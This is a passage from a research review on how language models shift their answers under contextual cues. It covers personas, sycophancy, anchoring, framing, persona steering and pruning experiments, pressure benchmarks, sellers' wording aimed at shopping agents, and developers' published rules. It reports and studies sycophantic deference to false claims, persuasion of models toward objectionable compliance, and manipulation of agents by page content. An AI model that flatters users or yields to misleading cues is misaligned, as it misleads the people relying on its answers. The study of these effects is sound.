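
Personas can also change a model's answers too little. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) told open models to play a student who is bad at mathematics and gave them school-level word problems. Qwen-2.5-14B still answered 91% correctly, compared with 92.5% when it played a strong student. In the paper's opening example, a model asked to be a six-year-old still gives the melting point of iron as 1,538 degrees Celsius.

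Dong and colleagues attribute this to post-training, which rewards models for being knowledgeable and helpful and so makes it harder for them to play roles that require neither. The resistance varies a lot between models. Llama-3.1-8B got 43% right as the weak student and 83.5% as the strong student, while OLMo-3.1-32B got 19% and 89%.

The researchers found that they could overcome the resistance by amplifying the persona. At each step, they calculated the model's score for every possible next token twice, once with the role in the system prompt and once with a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then combined the two:

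adjusted score = score with role + α × (score with role − score with default prompt)

At α = 0 the model behaves as usual, and a higher α exaggerates the role's effect. With α at 2, Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy as the weak student fell from 91% to 11%. So the role had already been shifting token scores towards wrong answers, but not by enough to change which token scored highest. A test of final answers alone would have shown almost no persona effect.

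The same amplification setting also lowered accuracy in the strong student role from 92.5% to 75.5%, though that role called for good answers. Amplification made models told to answer only questions in one field better at refusing questions outside it, but most also refused more of the questions they were supposed to answer.

These results are consistent with those from the moral questionnaire if personas affect opinions and abilities differently. Training strongly reinforces the one right answer to a sum, whereas respect for authority has no single correct rating and the training text includes many people who hold each view. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same models, with the same personas, both opinion and ability questions.

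### Do persona effects carry over?

Zhou and colleagues tested whether measurements of how a persona changes one model's answers also apply to other questions, prompts or models. They used 57 attributes, including age, religion, work habits and attitude to risk. From 181 questions, they estimated how much post-training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect, then predicted the effects on 45 new questions.

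Within one model, some of the pattern carried over to the new questions. In six of the seven pairs, a separate multiplier for each attribute and task predicted these questions better than a single multiplier did. The improvement was small, and it passed the strictest statistical test only in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5.

Much less carried over from one model to another. When one model's pattern of multipliers was applied to another model, with only its overall strength adjusted, the predictions were worse than with a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases. Knowing that post-training made one model more responsive to religion than to age, for example, therefore helps little in predicting what it did to another.

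Replacing the worked examples or changing the persona's country often left the pattern usable. Rewording the prompt disrupted it more, and in all six models tested, measuring the effects again gave better predictions than reusing the old measurements. The old and new patterns correlated at only 0.15 to 0.63 once the researchers subtracted the high average that every multiplier shared. Without that subtraction, the shared average could raise the correlations to between 0.97 and 0.99.

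These tests used small open models and forced choices between two answers, so larger models writing freely may be more consistent. Measuring again also takes many prompts. Updated estimates beat both ways of reusing the old ones once there were 64 questions per attribute, which required about 36,700 prompts for each pair of models.

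## Do these effects share one cause?

These effects probably don't all share one cause. The best evidence for a shared cause covers only factual claims. Models that defer to a user's false statement also tend to accept statements from experts, textbooks and tools, partly through the same weights. No such link has been demonstrated for framing effects, anchoring, nudges and persona cues, and a model that resists one of them is often susceptible to another.

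### What would make this a distinct failure mode?

If oversensitivity to cues were a single failure mode, models that were more susceptible to one cue would also be more susceptible to others. For example, a model that followed defaults too readily would also anchor too strongly. Weakening the shared mechanism would reduce all the effects. Both patterns would have to remain after researchers accounted for differences in the models' general ability and for random variation.

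That last condition matters because small models do worse at most things, so a comparison of small and large models could show anchoring and default-following rising together even if the two were otherwise unrelated. Random variation can also be mistaken for a cue effect when a measure ignores the direction of a change. Persona effects seem distinct from this noise, since Costa and colleagues found almost no correlation between how far personas moved a model and how consistently it answered.

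Effects of different sizes can still share a cause. A cue that adds 1 to the log-odds of a response raises its probability from 50% to 73%, but only from 98% to 99.3%. Effects that run in opposite directions, or models that change rank when the cue changes, would be stronger evidence against a shared cause than differences in size.

### Approval, overweighting and source inference

One candidate cause is training on human approval, which can reward agreement with the user. This explains sycophancy well, but it doesn't explain why a randomly generated number would shift a model's estimate.

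Another possible cause is that models give too much weight to information in their context, whoever supplies it. This could explain why they are swayed by users, advisers, defaults and anchors. It fits framing effects less well, because both versions of a framing problem contain the same facts. It may also only rename the behaviour, unless it predicts something more, such as that reducing a model's deference to users will also reduce its deference to textbooks.

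A model may also infer from the context what kind of text or speaker it is continuing, and answer accordingly. It learned to predict encyclopedia articles, arguments between strangers and poorly done homework, and a cue may indicate which of these it is continuing.

The three explanations are compatible. Training on ordinary text could teach a model to associate cues with answers, and training on approval could then strengthen some of those associations.

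### How a few sentences can change the inferred source

Let c be the context, x the text that comes next, and f the kind of source that the text comes from. The probability of x is the sum of its probabilities together with each possible source:

p(x|c) = sum over f of p(x, f|c)

Each term in that sum is the probability of the source given the context, multiplied by the probability of the text given both:

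p(x|c) = sum over f of p(x|c, f) × p(f|c)

The model's prediction is a mixture of what each possible source of the text would write, weighted by how likely that source is given the context. By Bayes' rule, the weight p(f|c) of source f in context c is proportional to p(c|f) × p(f), so every sentence in the context can change the weights.

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to argue for a separate control channel. Its example is a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit, which a few Reddit-like sentences could tip into "Reddit mode". To use invented numbers, suppose the model initially assigns a 90% probability to the text being a Wikipedia article. Each chatty sentence is four times as likely on Reddit as on Wikipedia, whatever came before it. The next sentence states an unsupported opinion 60% of the time on Reddit and 5% on Wikipedia.

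| Chatty sentences so far | Probability of Reddit | Probability that an unsupported opinion comes next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 31% | 22% |
| 2 | 64% | 40% |
| 3 | 88% | 53% |

After two sentences, for example, the odds that the text is from Reddit are (10 ÷ 90) × 4 × 4, or about 1.78, a probability of 64%. The probability of an unsupported opinion is then 0.64 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.05, or about 40%. The chatty sentences nearly quadrupled that probability, although they contain no evidence on the subject.

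A model could make this inference perfectly and still be oversensitive. If texts that open with a confident mistake usually repeat it, a model can predict the continuation accurately by repeating the mistake, even though the answer is wrong.

The formula alone isn't evidence that models work this way, because it holds for any probability distribution and any way of sorting texts into sources. It becomes testable with a further assumption about how evidence for a source accumulates. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested one such assumption. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 sample answers from a persona, such as a psychopath, while also adding a steering vector for that persona to its internal activity. Their equation for the model's belief in the persona is:

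log-odds of the persona = b + a × m + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here b is the starting log-odds, m is the steering strength and N is the number of sample answers. The constant a sets the effect of steering, γ sets the effect of the samples, and α makes each further sample count for less. Steering acts like a change in the model's prior belief, the samples act like evidence, and their effects add.

After fitting the four constants, Bigelow and colleagues predicted the model's answers at steering strengths left out of the fit, with a correlation of 0.98. The equation also explains why behaviour can change suddenly. A step in log-odds changes a probability much more near 50% than near 0%, so a few more samples can take a model from rarely answering in character to usually doing so.

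These experiments used small open models and mostly yes-or-no questions about personas. Dozens of sample answers are also a much more explicit cue than a ticked box or the word "die", so the same equation may not describe how models respond to those subtler cues.

### Persona directions inside the model

If a model infers who is speaking, its internal activity should reflect that inference. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, averaged its internal activity over its answers in each role, and found the directions along which these averages differed most.

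In all three models, the leading direction ran from fanciful characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to roles close to the usual assistant, such as a consultant or a reviewer. The roles' positions along this direction correlated at more than 0.92 between every pair of models. Gemma's base version had almost the same directions as its chat version, which suggests that they come largely from pretraining.

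The direction also affects behaviour. Qwen normally replied that it was Qwen, a language model, when asked its name while playing a debugger. When Lu and colleagues pushed its activity away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

Ordinary conversation can move a model along the same direction. The content of a user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along it. Coding requests kept models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's nature moved them away from it. Some of this may reflect subject matter, since a reply about grief would differ from a reply about code even if the persona stayed the same.

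This supports source inference as an explanation of persona effects, but it doesn't show that defaults, anchors or gain and loss wording act through the same direction. Even personas vary along more than one direction, and the researchers needed between 4 and 19 to capture 70% of the variation among roles.

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, found further divisions when they tried to steer 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Sycophancy was among the easiest to amplify. All nine traits related to working as an agent were already strong and hardly moved. Of 19 general traits, 16 were steerable in Qwen but only 7 in gpt-oss. When the researchers steered Qwen towards two traits at once, the traits sometimes weakened each other, which a single scale of suggestibility would not predict. These results call for some caution because gpt-oss-20b also scored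 the answers, including its own.

### Who has to make a false claim?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (October 2026) tested the approval and overweighting explanations most directly. They took multiple-choice questions that two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna), Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had answered correctly, and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. The wrong option was the one another model had rated the most plausible mistake. The added sentence attributed the answer to the user, a friend, an expert, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

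Models adopted wrong answers from every kind of source, but credible sources changed their answers far more often than the user did. When the user and a credible source gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly adopted the source's. A lookup tool had a particularly strong effect, and for most models a user's report of what the tool had returned was nearly as effective. But the user's role also had some effect, since an unsupported claim had more influence when it came from the user than from a friend.

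The researchers also told models that a source was correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Models followed the source more often as its stated accuracy rose, as Bayes' rule would require. By contrast, the models Wang and colleagues tested barely distinguished users who said they were beginners from those who said they were professors. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), however, cites earlier work in which a source's authority did matter. Wang's models were much smaller, and their users vouched for their own expertise, which a model might reasonably trust less than a record of accuracy.

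Shapira and colleagues tested whether models agree in order to please the user. They told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and the user's false claim had about the same effect either way. The models understood the difference, because they used it correctly in a separate game where one option earned points only if the user received the reply.

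This is good evidence that the models weren't adjusting their answers to the audience. It doesn't rule out approval training as the origin of the habit, because training could make a model defer automatically, even where nobody will reward it. The prompts in both conditions also stated that only correctness affected the model's score, which may have suppressed any attempt to please.

A model's written reasoning gives a further hint about causes. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examined 1,462 sentences that locked a small reasoning model into a user's wrong answer. The model built a plausible but false argument in 41% of them and treated the user's suggestion as a constraint in 22%. It put validating the user ahead of being correct in only 6%. But models don't always write down what drives their answers, so the 6% figure is weak evidence against approval as a cause.

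### Do deference and useful updating move together?

Shapira and colleagues next added questions that models had got wrong, each paired with a claim endorsing the correct answer. These questions made up half the test, so accepting the claim was right half the time. Claude Opus 5 accepted claims from users 21% of the time and claims from credible sources 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% for users and 98% for credible sources.

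Opus 5 would score much better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also accepted claims from credible sources far less often, including correct claims. It distinguished less sharply between users and credible sources, too. Replacing the user with a credible source multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.4 for Opus 5 and about 14 for Sonnet 5, although the second figure is imprecise because Sonnet 5's 98% acceptance rate for credible sources is so close to the ceiling.

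Comparing models can't establish a shared cause, because a model that is more certain of its own answers will resist contradiction from anyone. The researchers therefore also changed individual models' behaviour, using two system prompts that warned against agreeing too readily with the user and, in two open models, activation steering. Interventions that reduced deference to users also reduced acceptance of credible sources. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones.

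These correlations make differences between models an unlikely explanation, but they don't prove a shared mechanism. A remedy could make a model generally stubborn by acting on two separate mechanisms. Most claims from experts and textbooks also reached the model inside the user's message, so a model told to doubt the user had some reason to doubt those claims too. The correlations show that the drops were proportionate, but not that they were equal or unavoidable. The frontier result comes from two prompts and four models.

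### Removing a thousand weights

The pruning experiment gives more direct evidence of a shared mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Shapira and colleagues looked for weights that supported deference to users. They estimated the effect of deleting a weight w from the model's loss ℓ, which is higher when a response is less likely:

predicted change in loss = −w × (rate of change of ℓ with w)

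The researchers gave each weight a score, averaged over 512 examples of a model giving in to a user. A high score meant that deleting the weight should make giving in less likely. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one in ten million of the model's weights.

With wording like that in the examples, Llama gave in to users 37.5% of the time on new questions, down from 57.4%. Deleting 1,000 random weights of similar size changed nothing. General abilities stayed close to their original level, and the models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt.

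The examples used to choose which weights to prune did not involve outside sources, but pruning also reduced the influence of reliable sources. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds towards the answer it supported.

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer from the user | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Wrong answer from a reliable source | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
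| Correct answer from a reliable source | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, pruning reduced the effect of useful corrections by 53% and the effect of the user's false claims by 35%. In Qwen, the reductions were 25% and 42%. The models' responses to corrections and to false claims are therefore connected, but pruning does not weaken them in a fixed ratio.

The researchers then repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights this search selected, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen matched the original set. When they repeated the original search with new examples, 85% and 70% matched, while a search based on recalling facts matched about 1%. So the overlap is much larger than factual questions alone would produce, but much smaller than it would be if both searches had found the same mechanism.

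It is unclear what the shared weights do. The model might use them to weigh evidence, or only to copy an option named in the prompt into its answer. Llama's results somewhat favor copying, because when a reliable source cast doubt on a correct answer without naming another, pruning the weights reduced the effect only from 4.24 to 3.68. Qwen's results don't favor copying, because pruning reduced the effect of the same kind of doubt by about 40%.

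Pruning also did not consistently reduce excessive praise for users' work or deference to their moral views. Even "sycophancy" may therefore cover several mechanisms.

### What happens after a biased user message?

If models continue the kind of reasoning they see, a user who shows a particular bias should bring out the same bias in the model. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs) tested this in August 2026 with eight older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B. Each model made decisions with no earlier message, after a neutral user message, and after a user message showing one of nine biases. The 24,300 biased messages covered every pairing of a user's bias with a bias measured in the model.

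The researchers compared a model's answers to a neutral and a slanted version of each decision to get a bias score between −1 and 1, then took its absolute value. With no earlier message, the average was between 0.34 and 0.44. Adding a neutral message raised it by 0.02 to 0.09 in seven models and lowered it by 0.10 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing the neutral message with a biased one lowered it significantly in five models and raised it significantly only in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

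The effect on the model depended on which bias the researchers measured, not on whether the user showed the same bias. The planning fallacy, or underestimating how long a task will take, increased in all eight models, while the messages hardly affected anchoring.

This counts against the simplest version of source inference, in which a model imitates whatever reasoning it has just read. A subtler version could still hold, since a model may have learned that an assistant's reply often corrects a user's obvious mistake. Weerasekara and colleagues similarly suggest that an explicit bias triggers resistance learned in training. However, the scores don't distinguish the direction of a change, so some of the increase after a neutral message could be ordinary brittleness.

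### The case against a single cause

The same models can shift in the human direction in response to one cue and in the opposite direction in response to another. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* averaged effects across seven models, with positive scores meaning the human direction. The average was +0.163 for anchoring and −0.336 for framing, but there were only five test items per bias. Chandramouli and Gernand found framing effects in the human direction in all six of their models, so the sign of a framing effect can depend on the models and the task. Emotional stories had almost no effect on decisions governed by explicit rules.

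Resistance to one cue also does not predict resistance to another. GPT-4o mini was the least susceptible of 15 models to personas on the moral questionnaire, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most. But on the disease problem and its variants, switching from gain to loss wording changed GPT-4o mini's answers more than twice as much as Gemini's. GPT-4o mini also had the smallest nudge effect of 17 models on the shopping site, yet it accepted every default in the basket game. These tests differ in more than the cue, but a strong general tendency should have appeared despite those differences.

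Attempts to find separate mechanisms inside models have been inconclusive. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of bias in three older models. Prompts that warned against a bias greatly reduced the tendency to pick the first option listed, but made judgment biases such as anchoring slightly worse. In Qwen2.5-72B, judgment biases also needed steering seven to ten times as strong as stereotypes and option-order effects did.

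The researchers conclude that the biases form two clusters. But a steering direction taken from one family reduced bias in the others almost as well as in its own, and even random directions reduced it. Steering may have worked mainly by disrupting the models. If so, these results are weak evidence about whether the biases share a mechanism.

### How far does "one failure mode" hold?

A shared cause is best supported for claims about factual answers. When researchers change a single model, its deference to users and its acceptance of other sources rise and fall together. The two behaviors also depend on some of the same weights, though the evidence for this comes from only two small models.

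For the wider set of cues, "oversensitivity" means only that an answer changes more than it should, and several mechanisms can cause that. Source inference plausibly explains persona effects. It might also explain why gpt-oss-120b followed the group in Asch's test only when the prompt named the experiment, but nobody has traced that result to an inferred source.

A stronger test would ask many models of similar ability the same new questions with defaults, anchors, opinions, personas and reworded options. It would also include neutral rewordings to measure brittleness. If susceptibility to one cue still predicted susceptibility to the others after accounting for brittleness, researchers could prune the weights behind one effect and check whether the others weakened. Without such results, a developer who has reduced a model's sycophancy has little reason to assume it will also ignore a preselected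 option.

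## When does useful controllability become manipulability?

Controllability becomes manipulability when a model changes its answer with neither a request from someone entitled to direct it nor a good reason to change, or when it changes much more than the request or reason supports. A model is steerable if someone entitled to direct it can get the behaviour they ask for, and manipulable if instructions from anyone else, or cues that give no good reason, easily change its behaviour. One model can be both, because every kind of cue reaches it through the same context.

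### What responsiveness is good for, and what it costs

Much of a model's usefulness depends on how strongly it responds to context. A nine-year-old and a nurse need different explanations of how an inhaler works. A trainee counsellor can practise on a model that plays a hostile client, but only if it plays the part convincingly. Someone preparing for a debate on rent control wants the best case for each side. A model that gave everyone the same view would be little help with that, and would also press one opinion on a very large number of people.

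Users also need to be able to correct a model, and the previous section's results for Claude Opus 5 suggest that this can be difficult when a model is hard to mislead.

The same responsiveness also causes problems. Shopping agents often keep whichever product the shop has preselected. A model's advice can change with how a user happens to word the odds. A model that adapts to a user's opinions may also repeat them back and make them seem more authoritative.

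Scale makes these harms worse. A sales trick that fools one shopper leads to one bad purchase, but a trick that works on a popular model will probably work on many agents built on that model.

### Three criteria

Three questions help to separate useful control from manipulability:

- Entitlement: does whoever supplied the cue have the right to direct the model on this matter?
- Relevance: does the cue give a reason that bears on the question?
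- Proportion: is the shift about as large as the request or the reason supports?

A cue can properly change a model's behavior if its source is entitled to direct the model or if the cue is relevant evidence. It doesn't have to meet both conditions. A developer can ask a model to write in Welsh without giving a reason, and a weather forecast can change an agent's travel plans even though the forecaster has no right to direct the agent. The change should also be proportionate. A request should produce the requested change without side effects, while the response to evidence should match the shift that Bayes' rule would give, as far as anyone can estimate it.

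| Cue | Entitlement | Relevance | Proportionate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pharmacy's system prompt makes the model "Max", a breezy shop assistant | The pharmacy may set tone and topics | No bearing on which drugs are safe together | Large in tone, none in medical facts |
| A user says that an answer is wrong | The user may direct the work | Depends on what the user knows or can show | Anything from none to a full reversal |
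| A seller labels a product "recommended" | None | Weak, unless someone independent chose the product | Small |
| A user mentions voting for a left-wing party | The user may ask for a partisan answer, but has not | Bears on the user's own choices, not on facts | Large for "Which party suits me?", none for "Did the tax cut raise wages?" |

### Where the criteria conflict

The pharmacy case becomes harder if the system prompt also tells Max to favour the shop's own brand. A pharmacy may decide what its assistant promotes, as it does with its human staff, but its wish to sell the brand is not evidence that the brand works better. One solution is for the model to follow instructions from those entitled to give them, but to let only relevant information affect what it presents as true. Max could then mention the own brand first but could not claim that it is more effective.

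That rule needs an exception for open role-play. A model that plays a weak mathematics student for trainee teachers should get some sums wrong. This deceives nobody, because the trainees know the mistakes are deliberate.

The distinction between doing and asserting also helps with corrections. Suppose a user who is writing an essay insists that the French Revolution began in 1798. The model should not abandon the correct date, 1789, because of a bare assertion. But the essay is the user's, so the model can write 1798 if told to, while pointing out the mistake. If the same user says that the essay is due on Thursday, not Wednesday, the model should accept the correction, because the user is the best available source on their own deadline. A test that counted every reversal as sycophancy would wrongly lower the model's score for accepting the new deadline.

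It is hard to tell from an agent's choices alone whether it gives a seller's label the right weight. Suppose the labelled product is the better of two in 60% of cases. An agent with no other information should be only 60% confident that the labelled product is better, but it should still choose that product every time. So following the label very often is not necessarily a fault. A better test is how large a disadvantage, such as a higher price, the agent will accept to get the labelled product. An agent that pays $15 for a labelled kettle when a similar one costs $10 is treating the label as much stronger evidence than an agent that uses it only to choose between kettles at the same price.

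The 60% may not last, either. Once sellers learn that agents follow the label, they have a reason to put it on whatever earns them the most, and the label stops being evidence of quality. A cue's relevance therefore depends partly on how models respond to it.

A user's politics are difficult for a different reason. The user has mentioned them without saying how they should affect the answer. Someone who mentions voting for a left-wing party and then asks whether a new tax is fair may want an answer based on their own values, the arguments on both sides, or a challenge to their views, and they are entitled to any of these. If the model assumes they want agreement, it repeats their views back to them unasked, but if it ignores the remark, it may miss what they care about.

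Under the criteria, the model should give left-wing and right-wing voters the same estimate of how much money the tax will raise. The criteria don't settle whether the tax is fair, but the model can explain which values lead to which answer, or ask what the user wants.

### Can models tell helpful pressure from misleading pressure?

A model can be stubborn and reject all pressure, or gullible and accept all of it. If a test counts only how often a model gives in to misleading pressure, a stubborn model scores as well as one that rejects only misleading pressure. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) therefore measures how models respond to pressure toward both correct and incorrect answers.

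They used 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two possible answers. After recording a model's first answer, they asked again with a line claiming that experts, or most people, endorsed one of the options. The line gave no argument. It pointed towards the benchmark's answer in some trials and away from it in others. The researchers also varied the strength of the wording and the surrounding prompt, and collected 972,000 responses from nine models, including GPT-4o and older Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Their measure is a ratio:

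Compliance Asymmetry = beneficial compliance rate ÷ harmful compliance rate

The beneficial rate is the share of wrong answers that a model corrects under helpful pressure, and the harmful rate is the share of right answers that it abandons under misleading pressure. If the ratio of the beneficial rate to the harmful rate is above 1, the model gives in to pressure more often when it is wrong than when it is right. A ratio of 1 means it gives in equally often in both cases.

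On factual questions with the strongest wording, GPT-4o corrected 20.9% of its wrong answers and abandoned 6.4% of its right ones, a ratio of about 3.3. On moral questions, the rates were 15.3% and 13.1%, a ratio of about 1.2. Across the nine models, the average ratio was 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones.

Pressure can do more harm than good even when the ratio is above 1. GPT-4o initially answered 84.7% of the factual questions correctly, or 847 out of 1,000. Misleading pressure on every question would turn about 54 right answers wrong, while helpful pressure would correct only about 32, because GPT-4o had far fewer wrong answers to begin with.

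Scores also varied widely around the average of 1.58. Three of the nine models scored below 1 on factual questions, meaning they gave way more readily when they were right. Qwen3-14B scored lowest, at 0.75. The difference between the factual and moral averages only just reached statistical significance in a one-sided test.

A model can favour helpful pressure even though the experts' endorsement looks the same whether it is right or wrong, because the model may be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its right answers but only 60% sure of its wrong ones, and assumes that experts are right 80% of the time. When an expert disagrees, the model should divide the odds of its own answer by four. Its confidence then falls from 90% to 69% when it is right, so it keeps the answer, and from 60% to 27% when it is wrong, so it switches. This model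 would correct every mistake and keep every right answer without knowing which experts to believe. A high ratio is therefore evidence that a model weighs advice against well-founded confidence, but not that it can recognise a trustworthy source.

### Doubts about the moral labels

A serious weakness of the moral result is that, before any pressure, the models did about as well as random guessing between two options. They matched the benchmark's moral answers 50.3% of the time on average, and GPT-4o matched them 48.6% of the time.

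If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, the distinction between "helpful" and "misleading" means little. In both conditions, the experts contradict the model's answer, and only the label differs. Almost any model should then have a ratio near 1, however carefully it weighs advice. Scores this low are also surprising for GPT-4o, and may mean that something went wrong when the researchers rewrote the benchmark's questions as pairs of options.

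Kim and Flanigan report two checks that make it less likely that the models changed their moral answers simply because they were unsure. Where a model gave its first answer a probability above 90%, misleading pressure overturned 41.2% of moral answers and 19.3% of factual ones. On questions where at least seven of the nine models agreed, it overturned 34.3% of moral answers and 28.2% of factual ones. The checks do not show that the labels are sound, because models can be confident and agree with one another while matching the labels only half the time. Kim and Flanigan treat the labels as a working reference, not as moral truth.

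One part of the finding that doesn't depend on the labels is that strongly worded pressure with no argument behind it changed about 37% of moral answers on average. The rate was 13% to 15% for GPT-4o and 62% to 68% for GPT-4o mini. An expert's endorsement may be some evidence on a moral question, but it seems too weak to justify so often overturning an answer that a model gave with over 90% confidence.

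### Are sellers already writing for machines?

Sellers who learn how AI agents choose products could adapt their pages to influence those choices. Frey and Ethayarajh use the term "mecha-nudge" for a change in how choices are presented that systematically influences AI agents without making the choice harder for people. For example, a seller might add "high customer satisfaction" to a listing. A person already reading the reviews may learn nothing from the phrase, but it could sway a shopping agent.

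To look for such changes, they measured how much a listing's text helps a model to predict an AI buyer's decision:

information in a listing = log₂ P(decision, with the text) − log₂ P(decision, without the text)

The unit is the bit. Suppose a model without the listing gives a 50% probability to the buyer's actual decision. If reading the listing raises this to 80%, the listing carries about 0.68 bits. If the probability rises to 100%, the listing carries 1 bit. If the listing misleads the model and the probability falls to 40%, it carries about −0.32 bits.

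GPT-5 mini played the buyer for the Etsy listings mentioned earlier and marked each one "select" or "pass". The researchers then trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to predict those decisions, some with the listing's text and some without it. They trained separate copies for listings from before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They balanced the data between the two decisions, so the text could add at most 1 bit of information about each decision on average.

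The later listings carried 0.143 bits more information than the earlier ones. Frey and Ethayarajh describe this as a rise from about 0 to 0.143. The zero means that the amount of information in new listings barely changed from one half-year to the next before ChatGPT, not that they contained none. In the abstract of the version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, they put the increase at over 40% of the maximum possible. If the ceiling is 1 bit, the older listings must already have carried at least 0.64 bits.

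Several comparisons make simpler explanations for the Etsy increase less likely. To test whether it came from sellers using AI to polish their prose, the researchers had GPT-5 mini rewrite older listings, which raised the information by only 0.018 bits. Drug labels, which specialists write from standard templates, showed no change over the same period. Adjusting for price, reviews, ratings and discounts lowered the Etsy increase only to 0.117 bits. The increase shrank over the year after ChatGPT's release and began to grow again in late 2024, when ChatGPT Search became able to read live listings.

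Frey and Ethayarajh had no data on what individual sellers knew or intended, and they note that some may have copied successful shops without thinking about AI at all. They also do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change. All the listings come from a November 2025 snapshot of the site, so the older ones are those that stayed online for about three years or more, and they may be unusual for that reason.

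The increase doesn't show that sellers gained sales from AI buyers, either, because the measure records how predictable a decision is, whether the model buys or passes. The word "junk" was among those that made GPT-5 mini's decisions most predictable, yet the model selected only 27% of the listings that contained it. The number of bits would also rise if the new wording mostly helped the model reject unsuitable products.

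Measurements in bits also can't distinguish manipulation from good description. A seller could add a table's exact size and type of wood, which give an agent relevant reasons for its decision, or empty praise, which does not. Either addition could make the agent's decision easier to predict. The ICML abstract also reports a study of people, which found little or no change in the information they could use. This suggests that buyers would not notice the change, but it leaves open whether their agents choose better or worse because of it.

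### What developers' published rules allow

OpenAI's Model Spec deals with entitlement through the levels of authority described earlier. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order as of September 2025: root rules, which nothing in a conversation can override, then system, developer and user instructions, then guidelines. In October 2025, the company clarified that a model may sometimes treat tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. On that reading, a user who asks an agent to check out on a shop's website has authorised it to follow the steps on the page, but not to let the page's content determine what it buys.

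The current version of the Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as reorganised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A new part covers how the model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand what a person wants. This applies to the voter whose politics the model remembers from an old chat. The memory is meant to help the model understand the voter's intentions, which is a narrower purpose than choosing conclusions the voter will like.

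OpenAI's rules leave users wide control over style. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the company dropped most of its detailed style requirements to give users' preferences more weight. But under principles OpenAI added in December 2025, models should refuse immersive role-play involving self-harm, sexual content or violence with users aged 13 to 17. The company also revised its guidance on false and unsupported premises in August 2026. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the rules already prohibited excessive agreement when OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

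Anthropic takes a similar approach to authority but relies more on explaining its reasons. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a constitution, published that January, which describes at length the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models and is also used to train them. Under the constitution, Claude should usually trust Anthropic most, then operators (businesses that build products on Claude), then users. It should treat an instruction inside a document or search result as information, not as an order. Operators may give Claude another name and personality, but they may not use a persona to make it abandon its principles or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Claude should also keep its values when someone tries to wear them down through role-play, hypothetical scenarios or persistent pressure.

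Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) showed in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* that ordinary social persuasion makes models more likely to comply.

Both companies' rules are more precise about who may instruct a model than about which information is relevant or how much it should count. Under either set of rules, a shop's page cannot give an agent orders. But a "recommended" label on the page is not an order, and a ranking of who may instruct the model does not settle how much weight the label should get. Worked examples could help with such cases, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. He considers the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice.

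Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic says Claude may not always live up to its constitution. When OpenAI tested its models against the Spec, compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The tests cover every kind of rule, including tone, so a model could score well overall and still yield too easily to a confident user.

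## Can oversensitivity be reduced without making models stubborn?

Researchers can make models less sensitive to bad cues, but most of the remedies tested sometimes make them less sensitive to good cues too. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept evidence has produced the most promising results, but it works only in some models and tasks.

A remedy succeeds if bad cues move the model less and good evidence moves it as much as before. Shapira and colleagues tried prompts and steering against sycophancy, but these also made models accept fewer claims from credible sources.

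### Longer reasoning

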